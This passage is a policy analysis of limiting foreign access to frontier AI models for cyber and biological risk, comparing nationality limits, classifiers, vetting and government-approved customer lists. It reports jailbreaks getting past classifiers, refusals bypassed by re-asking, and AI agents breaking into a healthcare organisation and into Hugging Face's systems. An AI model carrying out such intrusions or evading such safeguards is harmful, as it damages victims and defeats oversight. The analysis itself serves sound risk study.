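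Daybreak Red shows what a developer can demand from such customers. OpenAI reviews each organisation before approving it, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. The customer's administrators choose which employees get access, and the organisation may not resell access or build the model into products for outsiders. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and API requests to it must also come from a network address the customer has registered. OpenAI could add a rule limiting the model to US citizens and require each customer to certify that it complies. Defence contractors already work under similar rules, and a customer that lied would risk losing access and possibly being prosecuted.

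The provider would still depend on the customer's honesty and competence. An approved company could hire a North Korean who is using a stolen identity, and an approved employee could pass the model's answers to others. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI uses them alongside other safeguards. But if only a few hundred organisations have access, the provider knows which one to contact when something looks wrong.

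A nationality limit is much easier to enforce for a model like Mythos 5 than for one like Fable 5. It is also less necessary for Mythos 5, because the developer has already examined each organisation and its reasons for wanting the model. When Lutnick reopened access to Mythos 5 in June, he did not require a nationality limit for the approved organisations' staff.

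## What blocked attackers and defenders do instead

Blocking an attacker from one model reduces harm only if the attacker can't do much the same damage with another model or tool. Foreign defenders who lose access also look for substitutes, but they have fewer options because most won't buy stolen accounts.

### Harm prevented and harm moved

A substitute is often worse than the original but still useful, so the earlier formula for attackers stopped works better if it estimates harm instead:

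share of expected harm prevented = coverage × enforcement success × (1 − share of the capability replaced elsewhere)

Expected harm is the damage that attackers would probably do with the model's help if nobody limited access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit applies to the attackers behind 90% of that harm, the developer keeps out 30% of them, and those kept out can replace 80% of the capability they lose. The limit then prevents about 5% of the expected harm (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2).

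| Change to the example | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The limit covers every attacker | 6% |
| The developer keeps out everyone the limit covers | 18% |
| Nobody kept out finds any substitute | 27% |

Substitutes matter most in this example because the factor they reduce is the smallest of the three and has the most room to grow. A government can widen coverage by rewriting its rule and improve enforcement by demanding better checks, but it has much less control over substitutes, many of which come from foreign developers. Extending a limit from countries of concern to all foreigners mainly raises coverage, so it achieves little while the other two factors stay low.

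### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a convenient substitute because an attacker who has downloaded one needs no account. They are weaker than the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

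Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that the gap in hacking was six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*). The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released them under a permissive licence after vetted security partners had tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

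A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed on all 41 attempts to write an exploit that would run an attacker's code through the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the best models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found that the best closed models were more reliable in long operations.

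These tests overstate what an attacker loses by switching. The testers turned off the US models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. Some attackers will get more help from a weaker model than from a stronger one that refuses their requests.

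AISI warns against applying its estimate beyond hacking. For biology, the gap in general ability between open and closed models is only a rough guide. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average in May 2026, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, is therefore probably more capable overall than the mid-2025 models used in the laboratory trial with novices. CAISI also found that it blocked relatively few sensitive biology questions. Limiting access to closed models can now deny would-be bioterrorists only the abilities that newer models have added, and nobody has measured how much those abilities help in a real laboratory.

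### Substitutes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After the June order, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models, could reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated.

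Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its model back on sale. But according to CyberScoop, the security specialists who signed the open letter against the order also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If Anthropic's results are right, a blocked foreigner could have done the same work with Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. In that case, the replaced share was close to 100% for everything the jailbreak was known to unlock, and the limit prevented almost no harm from the jailbreak.

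Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend.

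By these estimates, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would appear roughly between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after April 2026. This assumes that open-weight models keep improving at the earlier pace and stay four to seven months behind the trend. AISI cautions that its measured gap may not predict how soon open models match a jump this large, so the real date could be well outside that range.

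Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data.

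A hostile service that lost Mythos 5 would therefore have lost a real advantage in writing exploits. It is unknown whether any such service had access, though a group linked to China was reportedly suspected of having it.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were using frameworks that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses with little supervision. The NCSC said the attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

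Security teams originally built such frameworks for authorised tests of their own defences. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, but that the frameworks worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly. The frameworks also generated a lot of suspicious traffic that defenders could detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

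Old models were often good enough for attackers. Johnson reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. The agent broke in after 90 minutes through SQL injection, a long-known technique for sending commands to a website's database. Loui said the safeguards on such models were easy to overcome.

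The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. This matters because better identity checks could reduce resale but would not affect downloaded models. Its account also doesn't show that access limits pushed attackers towards open models, since price alone could explain the choice. AISI compared the cost per task for pairs of models, using tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who had already chosen an open model for its price would lose nothing under a nationality limit.

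The developer can no longer see what blocked attackers are doing once they switch to another model. Anthropic discovered the Claude Code spying campaign because it could monitor its own service. Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. If switching makes an attacker much harder to detect, it could increase the harm, even with a weaker model.

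### Displacement in terrorism and ordinary crime

US airports put up a partial barrier to terrorism in January 1973, when they began screening all passengers. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, 1993) examined records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but terrorists took more hostages in other ways. Similarly, stronger defences at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials elsewhere increased. The detectors still protected air passengers, but counting only hijackings would exaggerate their effect on terrorism.

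Ordinary criminals often don't switch to another place or type of crime when a security measure blocks them. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons they could make, and the displacement was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. In 27%, crime also fell in nearby places or in types of offence that the measure did not target.

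Those findings are a good reason not to assume that every blocked attacker will find an equal substitute, but evaluations of street lighting probably underestimate displacement among skilled cybercriminals. A burglar who avoids a well-lit street has to find another suitable house and risk getting caught there. After a developer closes a hacker's account, the hacker can often connect the same framework to a different model within minutes. The evaluations may be a better guide to an angry person with little money, who might give up after a failed identity check.

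The June order blocked two models and left similar ones available, so Britain's experience with car theft is a closer comparison. From 1971, Britain required steering locks on new cars. A Home Office study, *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), found that thieves in London turned to older cars without them. West Germany had required locks on all cars, old and new, and thefts there fell substantially. No government can do the equivalent for AI, because it would have to add safeguards to copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

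### The formula for four attackers

The values below are invented, but they reflect the evidence on who the attackers are and how they respond. The values apply to a US limit on access by all foreign nationals.

| Attacker | Coverage | Enforcement success | Capability not replaced | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intelligence service | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Ransomware gang | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5% |
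| Lone attacker with little money | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16% |
| Employee who could steal the weights | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 38% |

An intelligence service needs the best exploits more than a ransomware gang does, so an open-weight model makes up for less of the capability the service loses when blocked. But intelligence services can afford front companies and borrowed identities, so few stay blocked for long. To prevent even a third of the harm from them, a developer would have to raise enforcement success from 0.1 to more than 0.8.

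A lone attacker is easier to keep out, but many lone attackers are American, so a nationality limit wouldn't block them. The limit works best against employees who might steal model weights, because a company knows its staff and a thief can't easily get equally valuable weights elsewhere. Limiting public access doesn't add to that protection.

### Defenders who lose a tool

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so limiting access also leaves some security flaws unfixed. That harm should be weighed against any attacks the limit prevents.

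Suppose attackers would do $10 billion of damage with a model, and a limit prevents 5.4% of it, or $540 million, as in the first example. Suppose also that foreign defenders would have used the model to prevent $3 billion of damage. They can replace 80% of what they lose, as the attackers can, but almost all of them obey the rule, unlike the attackers. The limit does more harm than good because the defenders lose 20% of the $3 billion, or $600 million of protection.

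If substitutes are equally good for both sides, they don't affect which side loses more. The difference comes from whom the limit keeps out, which is only 27% of the attackers, weighted by harm (0.9 × 0.3), but nearly all of the foreign defenders. In this example, the limit would do net harm if foreign defenders could prevent more than $2.7 billion of damage with the model. An attacker can also look for one convenient flaw, while a hospital has to protect all of its systems.

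American defenders also depend on foreign ones. The lead maintainer of curl, which many American companies use in their products, is Swedish. Under a strict nationality limit, he could not use the model to check his code. Mythos Preview found little wrong with curl, so the loss there would be small, but it could be larger for software that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

After the June order, foreign defenders waited longer than US ones to get their tools back. Four days after US organisations regained Mythos 5, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its foreign partners. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would join Project Glasswing. Meanwhile, an Estonian power company, for example, could have used GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, four days after the order. According to CAISI, that model has roughly the hacking ability of a closed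 model from February.

Open models work for defence. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

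Papadatos' point also favours restricting access, since it suggests that the same model may help attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, similarly warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. But an attacker's advantage doesn't justify a limit that attackers can evade more easily than defenders can. A rule that blocks both sides equally well, or that gives known defenders access, is easier to justify.

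### Customers who turn to foreign models

A foreign company that loses access without warning has a reason to reduce its dependence on American models, even after access returns. Open-weight models help because no provider can change or withdraw a copy that a customer already runs, as AISI points out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A customer could therefore switch to such models for much of its work without a large loss of quality.

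No public figures show how many customers switched because of the June order. Open models were already much cheaper, and some companies would have switched anyway. Others will stay with American models because they need the best performance or distrust Chinese suppliers. The 18-day interruption probably affected demand less than the possibility of another one, which Lutnick left open.

Lost demand also harms security. If a customer moves to an open model, the American developer can no longer detect misuse on that customer's systems, and the US government can no longer order the developer to cut the customer off. If the customer instead pays Z.ai or Moonshot to run a model, the money may help those companies improve their next model, which could shorten the American lead that the limit was meant to preserve. The first limit on a model may have little of this effect, but repeated limits would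 give foreign customers a stronger reason to prepare for another.

### When a temporary lead justifies delay

A limit that only delays attackers can still be worthwhile. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Delay is worth its cost if

harm prevented per month × months of lead + lasting benefit of repairs > cost of the limit

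Suppose attackers would do $1 billion of damage a month with a new model, open-weight models will catch up in six months, and the limit costs users $100 million a month. If the limit prevents 5.4% of the damage, it prevents $324 million over the six months but costs $600 million. If the developer could keep out 80% of the attackers, and those attackers could replace only 20% of the capability, the limit would prevent about 58% of the damage, or almost $3.5 billion, which would easily justify its cost. Once open-weight models catch up, the limit would still cost $100 million a month but prevent almost no damage.

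The limit has a lasting benefit only if it lets defenders fix flaws they would not have fixed otherwise, and fix them before attackers who get past the limit can exploit them. Defenders have been using AI to fix flaws quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. At that point, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

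A published fix can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A lead is therefore most valuable to organisations that can install fixes quickly. A hospital that takes a year to update its equipment gains little from six months' warning.

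The best time for a short limit is just after a large jump in ability, before other developers catch up. The title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) suggests that such jumps are still happening. In June, Mythos 5 had a lead that might have been worth protecting, but Anthropic was already supplying it only to selected partners. The order took it away from the foreign defenders among those partners, who needed the time to prepare as much as the American defenders did.

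## Rules that sort by conduct, vetting or capability

When the June order ended, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on general sale and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Neither decision depended on users' nationality. A developer can refuse dangerous requests from everyone, reserve some abilities for people it has vetted, or let a government choose the customers. Like a nationality limit, these rules miss attackers and obstruct harmless users, so they need the same scrutiny.

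### Blocking the request instead of the person

A request classifier applies to American and foreign users alike because it sorts requests by their content. Anthropic, for example, sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
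| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a "safety margin" and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin blocks more attackers who disguise their requests, but also more defenders. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

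Even so, a wrongly blocked request usually costs much less than a lost account. Suppose 5 million of a model's 100 million users do security-related work, the classifier wrongly blocks each of them ten times a year, and each block wastes $1 of their time. The total cost is $50 million, compared with $9 billion for shutting out all 90 million foreign users in the earlier example. Some users would lose much more than the average, however. For example, a professional who tests clients' defences may find that the model refuses most of the job.

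Classifiers work alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse prohibited requests, with classifiers that examine each answer as the model writes it. If they detect a possible violation, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. A flag can also lead to a review of other conversations on the account. This review matters against operations like the Claude Code campaign, whose operators split an attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

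A provider can review an account only if it keeps records. Some business customers want "zero data retention", meaning that the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. OpenAI does not grant this by default to users for whom it relaxes safeguards for security work. Monitoring therefore reduces the privacy of harmless users, including Americans whom a nationality limit would not affect.

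Attackers mainly evade classifiers with jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance that at least one gets through. But if each blocked attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance of success before that happens is only

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

With five accounts, the chance rises to 60%. Identity checks that make it harder to open a new account therefore make a classifier more effective, even if the provider ignores nationality. These numbers are invented and hold only if attempts are independent, whereas a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. On the other hand, one successful answer is rarely enough for an attack.

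This combination works best against non-state attackers, because it applies to citizens and foreigners alike and few such attackers have the resources to keep replacing accounts. A state service has more accounts and more patience, though it still risks revealing its methods. Classifiers offer little protection against a developer's employee who uses a version of the model without them.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

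In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
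- **Breadth** is how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

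The first two criteria concern what the model gives an attacker, the other two concern the technique itself, and none concerns who the user is. If Anthropic is right that other models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak was CJS-0. If the technique could have unlocked abilities specific to Mythos, it would have scored much higher. Neither score would justify withdrawing Fable 5 only from foreigners.

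Anthropic has a commercial interest in the scale because it just lost 18 days of sales over a jailbreak. Measuring severity against existing tools also favours developers, because a jailbreak counts as less serious whenever a competitor releases a similar model with weak safeguards. Someone who holds the capability-based view that Hoefer describes would reject that comparison.

### Vetted access for defenders and biologists

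A hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang may ask for exactly the same exploit. According to Anthropic, they differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier often cannot distinguish the two, and a passport check cannot either. Vetted-access programmes try to do so before relaxing a model's safeguards.

In spring 2026, OpenAI moved from restricting what its models do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable software. For a vetted defender, it wrote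 the exploit and tested it on a practice server, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger verification, would also run it against a live website.

In June, OpenAI said it judged applicants by their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen security for others. It did not list nationality. Approval covers only systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware.

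Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing more narrowly. The project began in April with about 50 partners, who soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people.

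Geography still mattered in the choice of new members. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report that they included organisations in countries friendly to the United States, such as Canada, India and Japan. Choosing organisations by country can reflect how far a developer trusts their governments and how easily it can vet the organisations. It is still much narrower than a rule about every user's citizenship.

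A developer can also restrict some of a model's abilities instead of withholding the whole model. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but keep the strongest hacking tools for a limited group of testers. Users who don't need those tools, such as accountants, lose nothing under such a rule. OpenAI has also tightened the conditions for newer models. It says it relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards only for users approved for Daybreak Red, the stricter tier of its cybersecurity programme.

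Vetting's main weakness is that it reaches too few defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times the number of Glasswing partners in June. Vetting 200,000 applicants at 20 hours each would take 4 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 people, and a faster check would admit more impostors.

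Small defenders are likely to wait longest for access. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on face automated attacks without the same help. OpenAI gives selected maintainers conditional access to a security tool, and Anthropic plans to prioritize maintainers of critical projects. But a volunteer in Nairobi with no employer to vouch for them remains harder to vet than a bank. A US nationality limit would be worse for this volunteer, because it would exclude them regardless of the evidence about their work.

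An attacker can evade vetting by setting up a convincing front company, recruiting an approved user or stealing an approved user's login. These attacks are within reach of an intelligence service but difficult for a lone attacker. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required members with access to its most permissive models to use sign-in methods that resist phishing. An approved organisation's staff can still misuse their access, so the developer has to keep monitoring them.

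Vetting biologists is harder. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it could exempt vetted customers from its biological classifiers, because vaccine research can resemble weapons research. But scientists with training and a laboratory may also gain the most from a model's help. Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed a check of his employer and credentials. Limiting an exemption to particular work would reduce this risk. For example, a laboratory that develops influenza vaccines does not need unrestricted help with toxins.

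### Customer lists approved by the government

On 26 June 2026, the day the US government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a short list of customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process less formally, as sharing names and receiving feedback. The company said it had agreed to the government's request as a short-term step.

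An approved list keeps out almost everyone, including American criminals whom the June order would not have blocked. In an emergency, it cuts off access more completely than a nationality limit does, but it is also more burdensome. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The burden may be acceptable for a few weeks while specialists test a new model, especially if customers can keep using the previous one, but it grows if the approval requirement becomes permanent.

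The government appeared to be moving that way in July. It launched Gold Eagle, a coordination programme with the AI industry that Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) describes as voluntary and without new statutory authority. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cites a CNBC report that Glasswing and Daybreak partners now needed government approval. Quartz (2026), citing the same report, describes the approval requirement as a plan the administration was moving towards. The White House called participation voluntary, but a company that had seen the June order might hesitate to refuse.

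The criteria for choosing partners are also unclear. In August, the administration and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but the government did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The public does not know the capability thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, so it does not cover the models a blocked attacker could most easily use instead.

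Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. An official could approve a politically friendly bank and delay its rival, and the rival would have no published standard to cite in an appeal. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' warnings about this kind of discrimination. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. This suspicion is unproven, and some secrecy is reasonable because spies could use a published list of partners to choose targets. Still, a government could keep the names secret while publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, likewise criticises unclear criteria and the lack of recourse for those left out more than tiered access itself.

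### The law on dangerous biological agents

The United States already uses nationality as one of several criteria for deciding who may handle dangerous pathogens and toxins listed as "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. The criteria come from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism act of 2002, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters.

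The law bars nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents. Iran and North Korea have been on this list for years, but China and Russia have not. The law also bars anyone who acts for a listed government. Most of its other criteria apply to Americans too. It excludes fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

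Everyone else still needs individual approval. Applicants submit fingerprints and personal details, which the FBI compares with criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Officials can also refuse people they reasonably suspect of being agents of a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years. The laboratory must register with the government, and each person must have a legitimate need for access. For the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring them afterwards.

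A Canadian scientist can therefore gain access, but an American with a serious criminal record cannot. The June order instead refused the Canadian and admitted Americans, in both cases without checking the individual.

The value of the nationality criterion depends on how much the individual check would miss without it. Suppose 5% of dangerous applicants are nationals of listed states, and the individual check catches 60% of all dangerous applicants whatever their nationality. Adding the bar raises the share caught from 60% to 62%:

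5% + (95% × 60%) = 62%

But the FBI may know little about an applicant's past in a hostile country whose police will not share records. If the check catches 10% of dangerous applicants from listed states, it catches 57.5% overall, and the nationality bar adds 4.5 percentage points. This gap in the records is a better argument for a nationality criterion than the claim that foreigners are dangerous in general, because it applies only to countries where the check works badly.

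The harm to innocent people is also limited. Only a few hundred institutions hold select agents, so the bar affects few scientists, although it can end the career of an Iranian who fled the government that the law is meant to stop. A similar rule could suit a version of a model without biological safeguards, which only a few laboratories need. It would suit a chatbot with 100 million users poorly, because no agency could check each user, and without those checks only the crude nationality bar would remain.

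Even the full set of checks has limits. The anthrax letters came before the rules, but Ivins kept his access to dangerous agents for several years after the checks began. Records show past convictions more reliably than future intentions, which is one reason the government later added suitability assessments and ongoing monitoring.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Access to an AI model also varies in depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares what can go wrong at each level of access. It is written for developers that give outside evaluators access to closed models to test them for dangerous abilities. RUSI published the paper with Google's support, and it draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

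Their matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. These are the ratings for three kinds of access:

| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Altering the model | Using it to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Reading internals, such as the weights | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |

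A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Nationality does not appear in the matrix. Hurel and colleagues treat state-sponsored groups as a main threat for most of the risks, alongside criminals, competitors and insiders, but they respond with access controls. These include security screening of evaluators' staff, logs of each session, hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically.

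Two incidents show why the depth of access matters. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Vetting the recipients could not undo the leak. In 2025, hackers stole the digital keys of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the keys to take data. A company can cancel stolen keys, but it cannot recover data already copied.

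Applying the matrix to the June order shows that the order treated very different risks the same way. It excluded both a foreign nurse who typed questions into Fable 5 and a foreign engineer who could copy its weights.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings, which are expert judgements, indicative. They also assume a contract between the developer and a known evaluator, so the proposed controls would be too demanding for ordinary customers. The basic principle is easier to apply to those customers: the more a person could do with their access, the more a developer should know about them and monitor them.

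### The rules against the three attackers

Developers usually combine several rules, so a nationality limit matters only for what it adds to the others. In the earlier example of a hostile intelligence service, a US limit on its own would prevent 4% of the harm. If classifiers, monitoring and vetting already prevented half the harm, and the limit stopped the same share of the rest, it would add only two percentage points. It would add more if it mainly stopped attackers whom the other rules miss, but a service skilled enough to get past those rules can probably also borrow an American identity.

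The table compares the rules one at a time. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence about each attacker, since nobody has tested these rules side by side.

| Rule | Foreign state service | Non-state attacker | Insider | Main burden on harmless people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on all foreign nationals | Covers most officers, but fronts and borrowed identities get through | Misses Americans; deters some foreigners with little money | Misses citizens; most useful for the few jobs with access to weights | All foreign users lose access |
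| Limit on countries of concern | Stops officers who use their real nationality | Covers some ransomware gangs, but few lone attackers | Misses citizens and recruits from other countries | Exiles and ordinary citizens of those countries lose access |
| Limit by corporate ownership | Fits known institutions and distillation; misses hidden fronts | Little effect | Little effect | Staff of the excluded companies lose access at work |
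| Classifiers and monitoring | Slow it down and leave evidence, but skilled teams find jailbreaks | Good fit, because they cover every user | Weak if staff have versions without safeguards; logs still help | Wrongly blocked requests and less privacy |
| Vetted access to the strongest abilities | Forces it to imitate or compromise an approved user | Keeps most out | Weak against an approved user or the developer's staff | Small and foreign defenders wait or miss out |
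| Government-approved customer list | Leaves few customers to infiltrate | Keeps nearly all out | Weak against an approved customer's or the developer's staff | Nearly everyone loses access; favouritism is hard to detect |
| Individual risk checks with a narrow nationality bar | Can catch known agents; the bar covers only listed states | Catches some people with criminal or terrorism records | Good fit if monitoring continues after approval | Delays, and exclusion of innocent people from listed states |
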